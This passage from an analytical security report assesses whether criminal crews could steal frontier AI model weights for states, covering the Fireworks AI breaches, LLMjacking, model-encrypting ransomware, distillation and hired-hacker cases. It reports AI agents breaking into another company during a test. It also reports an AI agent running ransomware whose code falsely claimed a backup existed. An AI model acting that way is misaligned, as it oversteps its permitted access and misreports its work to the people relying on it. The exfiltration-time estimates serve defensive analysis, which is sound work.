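The spies' methods would transfer most easily to the systems around the weights. AI companies use gateways and virtual servers, as other technology companies do, and the BRICKSTORM intruders were already interested in developers' mailboxes and source code. By reading these for a few months, an intruder could learn where a company keeps its weights, who can reach them and when it plans to move them.

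Taking the weights would be harder. An intruder hidden on a gateway still has to get the data out of the protected zone, and the zone's egress limit applies whether or not the gateway runs security software. Long hidden access would help an intruder prepare, or slowly send out fragments through the model's answers to customers, but it would not hide a transfer of terabytes.

Cl0p's method depends on the victim keeping valuable data in a widely used product that is reachable from the internet. A careful developer won't store its weights there, so the method would work only on a stray copy, such as one a researcher had put on a file-transfer server to share with a partner. Token theft has much the same limitation, since a token that opens the company's documents or customer records is of little direct use if it doesn't also give access to the weights.

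The approach used against Binance seems more worrying for an AI laboratory. The attackers targeted software engineers, whose work requires broad access and frequent downloads of unfamiliar code, and laboratories employ many of them. Binance also knew that North Korea was attacking it and had stopped dozens of attempts. A laboratory at SL3 should be harder to rob, because its engineers can't simply copy the weights. But if a single engineer's computer could lead an intruder to an unguarded copy, the intruder wouldn't need a year of concealment or custom malware.

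An intruder's client cannot assume that a laboratory will act on early warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI staff saw suspicious activity by the company's AI agents in June 2026 and let the test continue, weeks before the agents broke into another company.

### Whether AI agents narrow the gap

AI agents have made attacks cheaper and more persistent, but not yet quieter. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers use software, originally built to test companies' defences, that directs an AI model to find and exploit weaknesses. They keep costs down by using cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored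 groups were using one of these tools, Artex.

The NCSC found that the agents work faster than people, search exhaustively and learn from failures immediately. But it also found that they exploit familiar weaknesses, give the typical attacker no new capability and are noisy enough to detect easily, though it warns that future tools may put more emphasis on stealth. The agents mostly help crews break in, which crews already did well. Searching exhaustively is almost the opposite of what the BRICKSTORM intruders did, so a crew that used such an agent inside a laboratory would probably lose its access sooner.

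Hiding could still become less expensive. AI models are good at programming, including writing different software for each victim, and an agent needs no salary while it waits. A crew with few developers might therefore come closer to an espionage group's supply of tools. This is speculative, but Anthropic found a related change when it studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that orchestration, or how well attackers organise the work, separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones, and that technical skill no longer does. The sample leaves out anyone careful enough to avoid a ban, and a state client would want people that careful.

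The NCSC's view of AI's abilities became markedly more serious within a week. On 1 December it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) because two AI models had solved the hardest hacking exercise built by the AI Security Institute. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), nobody had planted a flaw in the simulated network for the models to find. The November findings described tools that criminals were already using, so both assessments can be right.

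If open-weight models continue to trail the best public models in cybersecurity by four to seven months, crews could have similar abilities by mid-2027, or somewhat later if the two models were not yet public in December. They could then find their own zero-days instead of paying hundreds of thousands of dollars for one, which would remove one of the espionage groups' advantages. A crew would still need to keep its agents from setting off alarms and leave a valuable network alone for weeks at a time when there was nothing useful to do there.

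## What criminals have done to AI companies so far

Criminals who broke into AI companies and their customers in 2026 mostly found ways to profit without selling a model. Some sold stolen access to models that kept running at the victim's expense, and at least one encrypted files and demanded a ransom. One group gained access to some model weights at a company that runs models for other businesses.

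### The two breaches at Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI runs open-weight models for more than 10,000 paying customers and also trains models on customers' own data. On 6 October 2026 it discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. The intruder used them to read settings from evaluation jobs in some customers' accounts, including "secrets", the keys and tokens that let one program log in to another (David, *Fireworks AI Breach*, 2026). Fireworks said in its first bulletin that it had found no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models, datasets or traffic.

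The second breach began on 23 October, when somebody attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) quotes Fireworks' statement that the intruder reached those machines the next day and ran an unauthorised workload, which affected more customer data. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that Fireworks detected this intrusion the same day and saw no further successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems after 25 October.

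Fireworks published a fuller account on 9 November, after Palo Alto Networks investigated. The intruders reached billing information such as invoices and payment history, though Fireworks doesn't store card numbers. For a limited number of accounts, the breach also affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg report, ties those losses to the early October breach. A person familiar with the second breach told Bloomberg that it involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

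Fireworks links the early October breach to a well-known criminal group that works for money. Claims Journal reports that Fireworks did not say who was responsible for the second breach, and the evidence Fireworks has described supports attributing only the first. Fireworks' update does call the second intruder "the unauthorized third party", which could mean the same group, and 杨 treats both breaches as a single criminal campaign.

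Three customers traced security incidents to Fireworks. Uber says an attacker used Fireworks's valid credentials to read driver's licence data. Cursor, which makes programming software, says someone used a key it had given Fireworks to open a store of records from its coding agents. Somebody then used passwords in those records to tamper with a programming extension that Cursor distributed. Notion, which makes workplace software, found that the exposed data included customers' conversations with its AI assistant. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) reports that under 1 per cent of workspaces were affected. David cautions that no public statement confirms that one intrusion caused all three.

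| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 October | Fireworks discovers the misuse of its credentials and starts containing it |
| 7 October | Somebody uses the vendor's credentials to read Uber's data |
| 9 October | Uber receives a warning and cuts its connections to the vendor |
| 23–24 October | An attack on a cloud provider leads to the second breach |
| 29 October | Cursor's marketplace serves the tampered extension for about 11 hours |
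| 2 November | Fireworks tells Notion about a small set of exposed data, which proves to be test data |
| 6 November | Fireworks tells Notion that the intruders may have reached customer data |
| 9 November | Fireworks discloses the effect on datasets and incomplete models |

Uber's alerts never went off, presumably because the attacker's activity looked like a vendor's normal work. The attacker also read Uber's data a day after Fireworks discovered the problem, and the connection stayed open until 9 October. At the claimed Berlin rate, a thief could move about 3.5 TB in those three days, which is nearly the estimated size of GPT-4's weights. A company that detects an intruder therefore also needs to find out quickly which of its partners the stolen credentials can reach.

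### Whether the thieves got usable weights

杨 renders "incomplete models" as the weights of unfinished models, which suggests copies saved during training. A copy from late in training might work almost as well as the finished model. But the phrase could also mean part of a finished model's file, which would probably be of little use. It is also unclear from Fireworks' wording whether the intruders copied the weights or only had access to them.

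Even a complete copy would probably not have been a frontier model. Fireworks mainly serves models that anyone can download, so its customers' own weights are likely to be customised versions of these. A customised version could be valuable to a customer's competitors, since it may reflect years of the customer's records, but a state that wanted general ability could download the original model.

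Customised models can also be much easier to move. Developers often store the customisation as an adapter, a small file of adjustments that works only with the original model. An adapter may be well under a gigabyte, so the breach is poor evidence that this group could get terabytes out of a network. It does show that a criminal group with no known state client reached a company's model weights using stolen credentials.

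According to 杨, the thieves wanted access tokens that they could resell. They don't seem to have come for the weights, and would have found the models only because they were on systems entered for another reason. But a crew that had a buyer for weights would presumably have looked harder for them.

Fireworks disclosed that the first breach had affected models 34 days after discovering it. Its first bulletin may have been accurate when the company wrote it, because investigators had only begun to look. But if a hacked company says it has found no evidence of stolen weights before it has examined every system the intruder could reach, there is little reason to think the weights weren't stolen.

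### Selling the use of a model

Security companies call the sale of stolen access to AI models LLMjacking. The thief steals a company's log-in or digital key for a model service and sells access to others, while the company gets the bill. Google and Mandiant reported on 2 November that they had investigated several such cases in 2026, in industries from banking to transport. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) reports bills of more than $100,000 in a day. At some organisations, the fraudulent charges reached $1 million in total (The Hacker News, *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million*, 2026).

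Resellers in one large campaign charged 40 to 60 per cent less than the normal price, according to Techzine's *Google: hackers built an attack campaign in six hours using AI*. If criminals sold $1 million worth of stolen use at that discount, they would take in $400,000 to $600,000. That is more than the $22,500 to $280,000 estimated earlier per victim when a crew steals data without encrypting it. The comparison makes LLMjacking look more profitable than it usually is, because it sets one of the worst reported cases against typical data thefts and assumes that the thieves resold everything they used. Still, a criminal with a working key can start earning the same day and doesn't need to persuade the victim to pay.

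Unit 42, the Palo Alto Networks team that investigated the Fireworks breaches, attributes the quick profits to the high price of scarce computing power. It blames the size of the losses on confusing billing and on services that, by default, let a customer's use grow without limit. A spending cap would therefore limit the damage much as an egress limit does for weights, and most companies could introduce a spending cap far more easily than an egress limit.

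Selling a stolen model would be harder than selling stolen access. Someone who buys access needs only an internet connection, not a data centre, and can test it with one question. The seller can also sell the same access to many buyers, and so doesn't depend on a single client who might refuse to pay or turn out to be an undercover police officer.

Stolen access to a model leaves the developer's monitoring and safeguards in place, and it ends when somebody revokes the key. These limits hardly matter to someone who wants cheap programming help, but they may matter a great deal to a government that wants to use a model in secret.

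Some attackers avoid the developer's monitoring without stealing weights. Techzine describes a group linked to China that runs open-weight models on computers it has hacked. Others try to reproduce a closed model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers this practice, called distillation. Some campaigns against Google's models have used more than 100 million prompts. The imitation may be weaker than the original, but the attacker never has to enter the developer's network.

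Criminals in this trade have begun to specialise, as ransomware crews did. Google found that some groups break in and pass the access to others, who resell it. One group, which Google calls UNC6780, has been planting malicious code in software packages that programmers download. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports that the group collects log-ins for AI tools and sells them to other criminals. Another suspected criminal used AI agents to steal thousands of log-ins in less than six hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026).

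Most of these log-ins would let a buyer use a model but not copy it. But malicious code on a programmer's computer can also collect log-ins for internal systems, and engineers at AI companies download many of the same software packages as other programmers. Someone trying to get into an AI company might therefore find a way in among the log-ins that criminals had collected for LLMjacking.

LLMjacking also gives some evidence of how criminals behave when staying unnoticed is profitable. Their sales stop when the victim discovers the theft, so they have as much reason as a spy to avoid detection. Yet in some cases they ran up more than $100,000 of charges in a day, which a finance department is likely to notice soon. A thief who stole a few hundred dollars' worth a day might have kept the same access for months.

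Criminals may still be right to hurry. A company can replace a stolen key at any time for unrelated reasons, and a criminal who has spent a month being careful then loses everything not yet sold. For the same reason, a crew would probably copy model weights as fast as the connection allowed. This suggests that the ransom business is not the only reason criminals prefer speed, and that a state client might have to pay them quite a lot to slow down.

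### Holding models to ransom

Google reported in September 2026 that both state espionage groups and extortion gangs had increasingly targeted proprietary AI research and models in the second quarter, including outside the AI industry. According to Techzine, Google also reported thefts of organisations' own models, prompts and research in sectors such as healthcare, media and government. Techzine's account doesn't identify the thieves or specify whether they took the weights or only the code and documents around them.

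Extortionists had gone after technical secrets before. In February 2022 a group called Lapsus$ claimed to have copied about a terabyte of data from Nvidia, whose chips train many of the largest models. It demanded, among other things, that Nvidia remove a limit on cryptocurrency mining from its graphics cards. Nvidia confirmed that the intruder had taken employee credentials and proprietary information and had begun leaking it. If the group did copy a terabyte, that is slightly more than GPT-4's weights would take up at 4 bits per weight. But Lapsus$ used the technical secrets to put pressure on their owner, as most crews do with personnel files.

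Publishing a stolen model would hurt some owners more than others. A company that sells access to its model could lose customers to free copies, while a hospital might worry more about patient records that the model had memorised. In either case, the crew still has to copy the weights but doesn't need to be able to run the model, which removes one obstacle to profiting from the theft.

A crew can also encrypt a model in place, without copying it out. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig described ENCFORGE, ransomware built to lock the files that AI systems depend on. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) counts about 180 targeted file types, including the common formats for model weights and training data. The program has no way to send data out, and Sysdig found no leak site. The owner would have to pay to get the model back, or train it again.

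Clark estimates that rebuilding a company's customised model costs between $75,000 and $500,000 in computing and engineering time. Coveware's median ransom payment of $150,000 falls within that range, so an owner without a backup might well find it cheaper to pay. If the training data sits on the same machine, the owner would have to reconstruct it first. Companies often keep several models on shared storage, and Infosecurity Magazine's *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* notes that the program locked every version there in one pass.

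This method suits a crew that cannot move terabytes unnoticed, because neither an egress limit nor the size of the file prevents it. The crew only needs to stay hidden until the encryption has done enough damage, which is how ransomware crews already work. However, the method is useless to a state client that wants the model, because the crew ends up with no copy and the victim knows about the attack.

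Encrypting weights would probably work badly against a frontier developer. The developer runs its model on many servers, so a crew would have to lock every copy and every backup to deprive it of the model. Extra copies give a thief more places to steal from, but they also make the weights harder to destroy. A laboratory that follows RAND's advice to keep its weights in only a few places should keep at least one copy out of an intruder's reach. A model still in training may be more vulnerable, since there could be few recent copies, and an attack might destroy weeks of work by a very expensive data centre.

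Sysdig attributes ENCFORGE's use to JADEPUFFER, its name for an operation in which an AI agent carries out the attack. In its first campaign, the agent locked 1,342 configuration records with a random key that it neither saved nor sent to anyone, so paying the ransom could not have recovered them (Clark, 2026, *JADEPUFFER*). The ransom note gave a Bitcoin address that appears as an example in programmers' documentation. Clark couldn't tell whether the AI model had reproduced the address from its training data or the operator controlled it. The agent's code contained a comment that the victim's data was already backed up to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of such a backup.

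ENCFORGE corrected the worst of these errors, since its operator should be able to recover the key. Sysdig also found labels in the attack suggesting that the operator was tracking several targets. In the first campaign, the agent worked out why a log-in had failed and fixed the problem in 31 seconds. None of this required much stealth. The agent got in both times through a flaw that the American government had listed in May 2025 as actively exploited.

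The evidence for a wider threat to AI models is thin. Sysdig, which sells security products, observed ENCFORGE on one server, which the agent had also entered in the first campaign. Clark refers to text "planted" on the target for the agent to read, which suggests that the server was a decoy, though Sysdig does not say so. If it was a decoy, the attack shows what the operator wanted to do but not that any company lost a model.

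### Why frontier weights are missing from these cases

None of these incidents is a confirmed criminal theft of a frontier developer's weights. As of February 2026, Google had not observed direct attacks on frontier models by advanced persistent threat groups, the well-resourced teams that usually work for states, according to SecurityBrief Asia. That finding doesn't cover ordinary criminals and reflects only what Google could see. By September Google was reporting more attacks aimed at proprietary models, so the earlier finding may be out of date.

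Crews may not have wanted weights. The group that breached Fireworks, for example, wanted access to resell, and LLMjacking pays quickly without a data centre or a terabyte-sized transfer. Free models that trail the frontier by a few months also reduce what anybody would pay for a stolen one. This lack of interest gives developers little lasting protection, because a crew would start wanting weights as soon as a client offered enough money for them.

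Better defences could also explain the absence. The criminals in these cases mostly hit targets that were easier to break into than a frontier developer's core network. JADEPUFFER entered through a neglected server exposed to the internet. Fireworks was a more serious target, with a valuation of $17.5 billion in July, but the second intruder got in through an outside provider that hosted research machines. A crew that succeeds against such targets might still fail against a laboratory that restricts copying of its weights and caps outgoing data.

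The Fireworks case should still worry frontier developers, because they also depend on outside companies and have research machines. RAND gave crime syndicates 3 out of 5 for finding other, less secure copies of the weights. If a cloud provider or partner with weaker defences holds such a copy, a strong core network does little to protect the weights. A developer would need to apply the same limits there or keep complete copies off those machines.

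Thefts may also have gone unnoticed or undisclosed. Uber's alerts failed to detect an intruder with valid credentials, and Fireworks took more than a month to report that the first breach had affected models. Fireworks also had customers to warn, several of whom then published their own notices. A developer that lost only its own weights might have nobody outside the company to notify and would have strong commercial reasons to say little.

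A crew that stole frontier weights for ransom would probably have gone public if the developer refused to pay, so the absence of such claims would be fairly good evidence that these thefts are rare. But a crew working for a state would have no reason to tell anyone, so it could have stolen weights without the theft becoming public.

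## What a crew could deliver to a state client

A government could hire criminals to steal model weights outright, pay them only for access to a developer's network and leave the rest to its own operators, or have them steal from a less careful company that holds a copy. In every case it needs a complete copy while the model is still better than the freely available ones, and some governments would also need the theft to stay secret afterwards.

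| Arrangement | Who breaks in | Who hides and copies | Defence that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole theft from the developer | Crew | Crew, possibly for months | Egress limit around the weights |
| Entry only | Crew or broker | State operators, for months | Separation of staff systems from the weights |
| Raid on a weaker host | Crew | Crew, for days or weeks | Few complete copies outside the developer |

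### Hiring a crew for the whole theft

A crew could probably manage the early steps, on which RAND rated crime syndicates highly. If its client pays for silence, it also has no need to send a ransom note. If nothing limits outgoing data, the crew may need nothing more to steal the weights. At the claimed Berlin rate, copying out the 1.4 TB version of Kimi K3.1 Pro would take little more than a day.

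Behind an egress limit, the crew would have to hide the weights in answers to fake customers. The earlier estimate of 188 days for a heavily compressed copy sent through a text service assumed 200,000 fake accounts, which now looks generous. In February 2026 Anthropic counted 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Chinese AI laboratories had used to question its models, according to Lawfare. A crew with the same number would need more than four years:

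188 days × 200,000 ÷ 24,000 ≈ 1,570 days

Anthropic found those accounts even though they were split among several companies, but it may have missed others. A theft that takes four years is pointless when free models are only months behind the best ones.

On a service that also sends images, having fewer accounts stretches the transfer from 3.7 days to about a month, so the crew's habits would matter a great deal. At the 16 per cent daily risk estimated earlier for crews using their usual methods, about one in 200 would last that long. A crew careful enough to cut the risk to 5 per cent a day would finish about one time in five. A client might therefore gain by paying a crew to be patient, but only where the egress limit is loose enough for a patient crew to finish in time.

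### Buying only the way in

Crews and brokers mainly have access to networks to offer, and they can hand it over in as little as 22 seconds. State operators, who are much better at waiting and staying hidden, would then carry out the long remainder of the theft. They would avoid the break-in, when intruders are more likely to set off an alarm.

The entry may not lead to the weights, though. If a laboratory separates its staff systems from its inference servers, the operators would still have to get into the protected zone, where the egress limit would slow them as much as it would a crew.

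A broker can also sell the same access to two buyers. If the other buyer is a ransomware crew, it will switch off security tools and encrypt files, and the investigation that follows could easily expose the state's operators too. Even before that, a security team responding to the first malware alert could cut off the access the client bought.

A capable state may not need this help against a particular company, since its own hackers are just as good at tricking employees. But a broker can offer access to networks that have already been breached, perhaps including those of suppliers the state had never thought of attacking.

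### Raiding a weaker host

A crew's ordinary methods are best suited to stealing weights held by a third party, such as a cloud provider, a testing partner or a company like Fireworks that runs models for others. If that host doesn't cap outgoing data, the crew can copy everything in days and leave.

At least one extortionist seems able to steal as much data as a large model's weights contain. The security company CloudSEK found two exposed servers belonging to a hacker called Azazel, an affiliate of the ransomware group The Gentlemen. *Ransomware Affiliate Double-Crosses Operator to Steal Victim Funds* (Muncaster, 2026) describes how Azazel broke into a medical-imaging company through an AI service that required no log-in. He then spent weeks working through its internal systems and compromised 6 TB of data. If he copied all of it, he took slightly more data than the full published weights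 of Kimi K3.1 Pro contain.

Azazel also had enough storage for a large model's weights. Most of The Gentlemen's affiliates rent temporary storage, but he kept a 29 TB server and a separate 22 TB vault. Either could hold 19.4 TB, the highest estimate for the size of GPT-5.5's weights. CloudSEK considers him much more skilled than a standard affiliate, so a client couldn't expect the same from whichever crew was available. Still, his victims included an AI company, even though nobody is known to have hired him to look for one.

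The raid fails if the host has no complete copy of a frontier model. It might hold only an adapter, an older model or a few of the layers. The number of hosts with complete copies matters as much as how well each one defends itself. Suppose a crew has a 5 per cent chance of success at any one host, a figure chosen only for illustration, and tries each host once:

chance of at least one success = 1 − 0.95^(number of hosts)

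The crew succeeds 14 per cent of the time with three hosts and 64 per cent with twenty. The formula assumes that a failure at one host doesn't alert the others, which is more plausible for twenty separate companies than for twenty attempts on the same laboratory. A developer can therefore greatly reduce this risk by following RAND's advice to keep complete copies in very few places, and by insisting on its own egress limits at any host that must hold a copy.

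### What hired hackers have done for states

The 2014 Yahoo intrusion is the best-documented case of a state using a criminal for a long, quiet theft. Most of the details come from *United States of America v. Dmitry Dokuchaev*, the US Department of Justice's 2017 indictment of two criminal hackers and two officers of Russia's security service, the FSB. These are allegations, although one of the hackers later pleaded guilty.

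The hackers got into Yahoo's network in early 2014 and explored it for most of the year. Alexsey Belan, already wanted in the United States for breaking into online retailers, found Yahoo's user database and the internal tool for managing accounts. In November and December he copied at least part of the database, which covered more than 500 million accounts. He also installed a program to erase traces from Yahoo's logs. The group kept its access for about two and a half years, until September 2016, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian FSB Officers And Their Criminal Conspirators For Hacking Yahoo*.

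The FSB also took part in the hacking. One of its officers, Dmitry Dokuchaev, used the stolen data to forge the small files that Yahoo's servers check to see whether a user has already logged in, and sent his superior instructions for using them. The conspirators got into more than 6,500 accounts. Dokuchaev also gave Belan help that an ordinary client could not have offered, including information about FSB investigations and the methods the agency used to identify hackers.

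Prosecutors did not publish the size of the stolen Yahoo database. If each account took up one kilobyte, which is a guess, the database was 500 gigabytes, a little over half the size of GPT-4's weights at 4 bits. So a criminal working for a state may have copied that much data out of a large technology company and stayed in its network for almost two years afterwards. But nothing in the indictment suggests that Yahoo capped the data leaving that part of its network, so the case doesn't show whether a criminal could get past such a cap, which is the defence that would matter most at an AI laboratory.

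China has used companies and freelancers for hacking. According to *10 Chinese Nationals Charged With Large-Scale Hacking Of U.S. And International Victims*, a March 2025 announcement by the US Department of Justice, staff of the company i-Soon hacked for at least 43 bureaus of two Chinese ministries between 2016 and 2023. They charged about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox. Sometimes a ministry asked for a target, and sometimes i-Soon stole data first and then looked for a buyer among the bureaus. The company also trained police officers to hack on their own. The announcement doesn't give the length of individual intrusions, and inboxes are tiny compared with a frontier model's weights.

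Prosecutors charged two freelancers at the same time: Yin Kecheng, who allegedly broke into networks, and Zhou Shuai, who allegedly sold what Yin took. American officials accuse Yin of involvement in a US Treasury intrusion that lasted from about September to December 2024, according to The Record's *US charges Chinese nationals in cyberattacks on Treasury, dissidents and more*, but they have declined to describe it in detail. In 2020, Zhou seemed to be working from a list of intelligence requirements that included telecommunications and border-crossing data. A state could add an AI company's weights to such a list without hiring anyone new.

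Evil Corp, a Moscow group that extorted at least $300 million from its victims, comes closest to being a ransomware crew employed by a state. Before 2019, Russian intelligence services tasked it with cyberattacks and espionage against NATO members, according to the British National Crime Agency's *Further members of Evil Corp cyber crime group exposed* (2024). The agency did not identify the targets or say how long the hackers stayed or what they took. American authorities accused the group's leader, Maksim Yakubets, of using his access to victims' computers to obtain confidential documents for the FSB, according to The Record's article *Eduard Benderskiy*. Using a crew this way takes little effort, because the state only has to ask what the criminals can already reach.

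Western officials call Evil Corp's ties to the Russian state exceptional. Yakubets gained them through marriage, since his father-in-law was a former senior FSB official, who later protected the group from the Russian authorities. Uren (2025), in *Russia's Cybercriminals and Spies Are Officially in Cahoots*, thinks such ties have become more formal since then. His evidence is DanaBot, malicious software that criminals rented out for stealing bank log-ins and cryptocurrency. According to American prosecutors, its developers also built a version for spying on diplomats, police and soldiers. This version ran on separate infrastructure and recorded everything a victim did, whereas in the criminal version an operator had to switch recording on. The developers evidently knew that espionage required a different product from their usual one, and they were able to build it.

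In the North Korean case, the state's hackers broke in before the criminals arrived. Unit 42 investigated a 2024 attack that used ransomware from a group called Play. Hackers linked to North Korean military intelligence had entered through a stolen account at the end of May and kept a connection open, with quiet spells, until early September. Then someone the investigators couldn't identify used the same account to remove the security software and launch the ransomware. Unit 42 has moderate confidence that the two groups were collaborating. The North Koreans may have sold the access or joined in as affiliates. Either way, an intrusion can apparently pass between a state and a crew after three months, though this one stopped being quiet once the crew arrived.

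### Whether the quiet ones were extortion crews

Most of the hackers who stayed hidden in these cases were in other lines of work:

| Case | How long access lasted | What the hackers took | Who did the skilled work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo | About two and a half years | User database and contents of 6,500 accounts | A database thief, with help from an FSB officer |
| i-Soon | Not disclosed for single intrusions | Emails and other data | Employees of a hacking company |
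| US Treasury | About three months | Not disclosed | Allegedly a freelancer who stole data for sale |
| Evil Corp | Not disclosed | Confidential documents | A crime group that also ran ransomware |
| Play | About three months | Log-in details; no bulk theft reported | State hackers, then an unidentified ransomware attacker |

Belan made money from stolen data, i-Soon sold services, and Yin broke into networks to get things Zhou could sell. They all earned more if their victims noticed nothing. Evil Corp used ransomware, but it also stole from banks with the help of its Dridex software, and software of that kind is useful only while nobody finds it. DanaBot also began as a tool for bank theft.

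The Yahoo case shows that a state can find a criminal willing to spend two years inside a target's network. It does not prove that a ransomware crew could do the same at an AI laboratory, because Belan's experience was in stealing databases from online companies without extorting them. A state that wanted a similar intrusion would do better to look among data thieves and the makers of banking malware than among the ransomware groups with the most victims on their leak sites.

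Some extortionists do work quietly, however. Cl0p stays silent until it has stolen from as many companies as it can, and Azazel spent weeks in one victim's systems before trying to make money from the theft. Neither is known to have worked for a state, but they are probably the best guide to what an extortionist could do with a state's support, because too little is publicly known about Evil Corp's espionage to judge the group's skill.

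### Whether the client would get what it paid for

Belan kept running moneymaking schemes of his own while he worked for the FSB. In November 2014, the month he began copying the user database, he altered Yahoo's search results to send people looking for erectile-dysfunction drugs to a pharmacy that paid him commission. The following year he forged log-in files for more than 30 million accounts, tens of thousands at a time, to collect addresses for spam. Either scheme could have led Yahoo to the espionage, but apparently neither did for a long time, perhaps as much because Yahoo's monitoring was weak as because Belan was skilled.

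A crew with stolen weights would be similarly tempted to deliver the copy to its client and then demand money from the developer for not publishing it. That would be a nuisance to a client that only wants to run the model, and much worse for one that needs the theft to stay secret.

The crew could also keep a copy to sell again, much as LockBit kept files that victims had paid it to delete. Yin and Zhou allegedly sold to several customers, only some of whom were connected to the Chinese state. A second sale would end any exclusive advantage for the first client and give investigators another chance to find the stolen weights, though the first client's copy would still work.

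Crews cannot always control their own members. Azazel used a private leak site called Leakned to collect ransoms without sharing them with The Gentlemen, in a scheme involving more than two dozen victims. A government that made a deal with a ransomware group's operator might find that the affiliate holding the weights planned to do something else with them. Operators can also mislead outsiders about how they discipline affiliates. LockBit once announced that it had blocked an affiliate for breaking its rules, but the affiliate stayed active and went on to prepare 127 more attacks, according to the National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*.

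A crew's carelessness might do the client as much damage as a betrayal. CloudSEK learned about Azazel because he left two servers full of stolen data exposed to the internet. If those servers had held a frontier model, strangers could have found it before the client finished copying it.

A state has some control over the criminals it hires. Belan lived in Russia, where the FSB could have arrested him at any time, and that threat presumably gave it more control over him than a contract would. The threat doesn't work on people abroad. Karim Baratov, whom Dokuchaev paid to break into individual email accounts, lived in Canada. Police arrested him there in March 2017, and by November he had admitted his part in the conspiracy, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. v. Dmitry Dokuchaev, et al*. Handlers can also be unreliable. DFRLab's *Take the Bribe but Watch Your Back* (2024) examines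 the case of a security officer whom Russia imprisoned for taking payoffs from cybercriminals.

### The client's alternatives

A state's own espionage group is better than a crew at nearly every difficult part of stealing from a well-defended developer, and it has no reason to extort the victim on the side. The main drawback of using one is that skilled operators are scarce and every operation risks exposing tools the state could have used elsewhere.

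A recruited employee could avoid the break-in. Kutscher's median of 122 days for North Korean IT workers is weak evidence about people hired to steal weights, because many of those workers could just do the job and collect the pay. At a laboratory with good controls, most staff can't copy the weights, but an insider could still tell the client where every copy is or approve a transfer that would otherwise look suspicious. Anthropic doesn't claim that its current protections would stop an insider working for a state.

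A client can also copy a model's abilities without taking its weights, by training another model on its answers. This practice, called distillation, requires access only to the public service. The fullest official account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory that the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published in September. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy. The agencies say the companies spread their requests over many providers and used middlemen to get around bans on customers in China.

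The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about this, which is a weaker charge than directing it. They work for a government that is competing with China over AI. But Anthropic and other developers had made similar complaints, and the scale is plausible. Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges. If an average exchange ran to 1,000 tokens of about four bytes each, the text would total 64 gigabytes, less than a fiftieth of the size of GPT-4's estimated weights. An egress limit would not prevent this, because the developer sends out the answers as part of its business.

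Distillation has limits. A White House memorandum from April 2026 acknowledged that the copies don't reproduce the full capabilities of the American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The copier also needs its own laboratory that can train a strong model, and outsiders can't query a model that hasn't been released. Moonshot AI, one of the six companies, also makes Kimi K3.1 Pro, and for a state that can download such a model, the main remaining reason to steal weights is to get a model that hasn't been released yet.

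### Why a state might hire a crew anyway

Hiring outsiders makes a theft harder to pin on a government. The FBI's *Beijing Leveraging Freelance Hackers and Information Security Companies to Compromise Computer Networks* (2025) describes this as "a layer of plausible deniability". In the Yahoo case, prosecutors named the FSB officers about six months after the intruders lost access. That example may be misleading, because the public knows only about the arrangements that investigators uncovered. A ransomware crew would also make the theft look like ordinary extortion, so a developer that found signs of a familiar group might wait weeks for a ransom demand before it suspected a state.

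Crews also reach far more machines than any spy agency would bother to attack. DanaBot alone infected more than 300,000 computers. By one count that DFRLab cites, hackers linked to Russia took 74 per cent of the world's ransomware revenue in 2021, so Moscow has a great many criminals it could ask for help. The data they hold may include a log-in for a cloud provider or for an engineer at an AI company, which its holder values at a few hundred dollars. At Yahoo, the conspirators searched the stolen database for users whose backup email addresses belonged to companies they wanted to enter. Developers should therefore treat a common password-stealing infection on an employee's computer as a possible way in for a state, even when ordinary criminals are behind it.

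The attempts are cheap as well. Baratov demanded about $100 for each account, and only after he had proved he had access. For the $1 million that RAND allows an OC3 operation, a client could buy 13 inboxes at i-Soon's highest price or 100 at its lowest. Paying only for results leaves the criminals to bear the cost of failed attempts. This suits a raid that takes days, but few crews would spend a year inside a laboratory for a fee at the end. The client would have to pay them as it pays its own staff, and would lose much of the saving.

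Even inexpensive attempts can do the client considerable harm if they warn the target. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and a crew that sets off alarms at one of them may prompt it to reset passwords, search its network and tighten its limits. Those steps could also expel an espionage group that had been there undetected for months. A state with a strong hacking service therefore has good reason to keep crews away from the developers and use them against suppliers and hosts.

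Russia, China and North Korea, where the documented cases come from, all have skilled hackers of their own. A government that has money and data centres but no such hackers would depend on outsiders for every stage of the theft. It would also have less control over them, since the criminals would probably live in another country. It could run a stolen model, but it might have trouble judging whether the people offering to steal one were capable of it.
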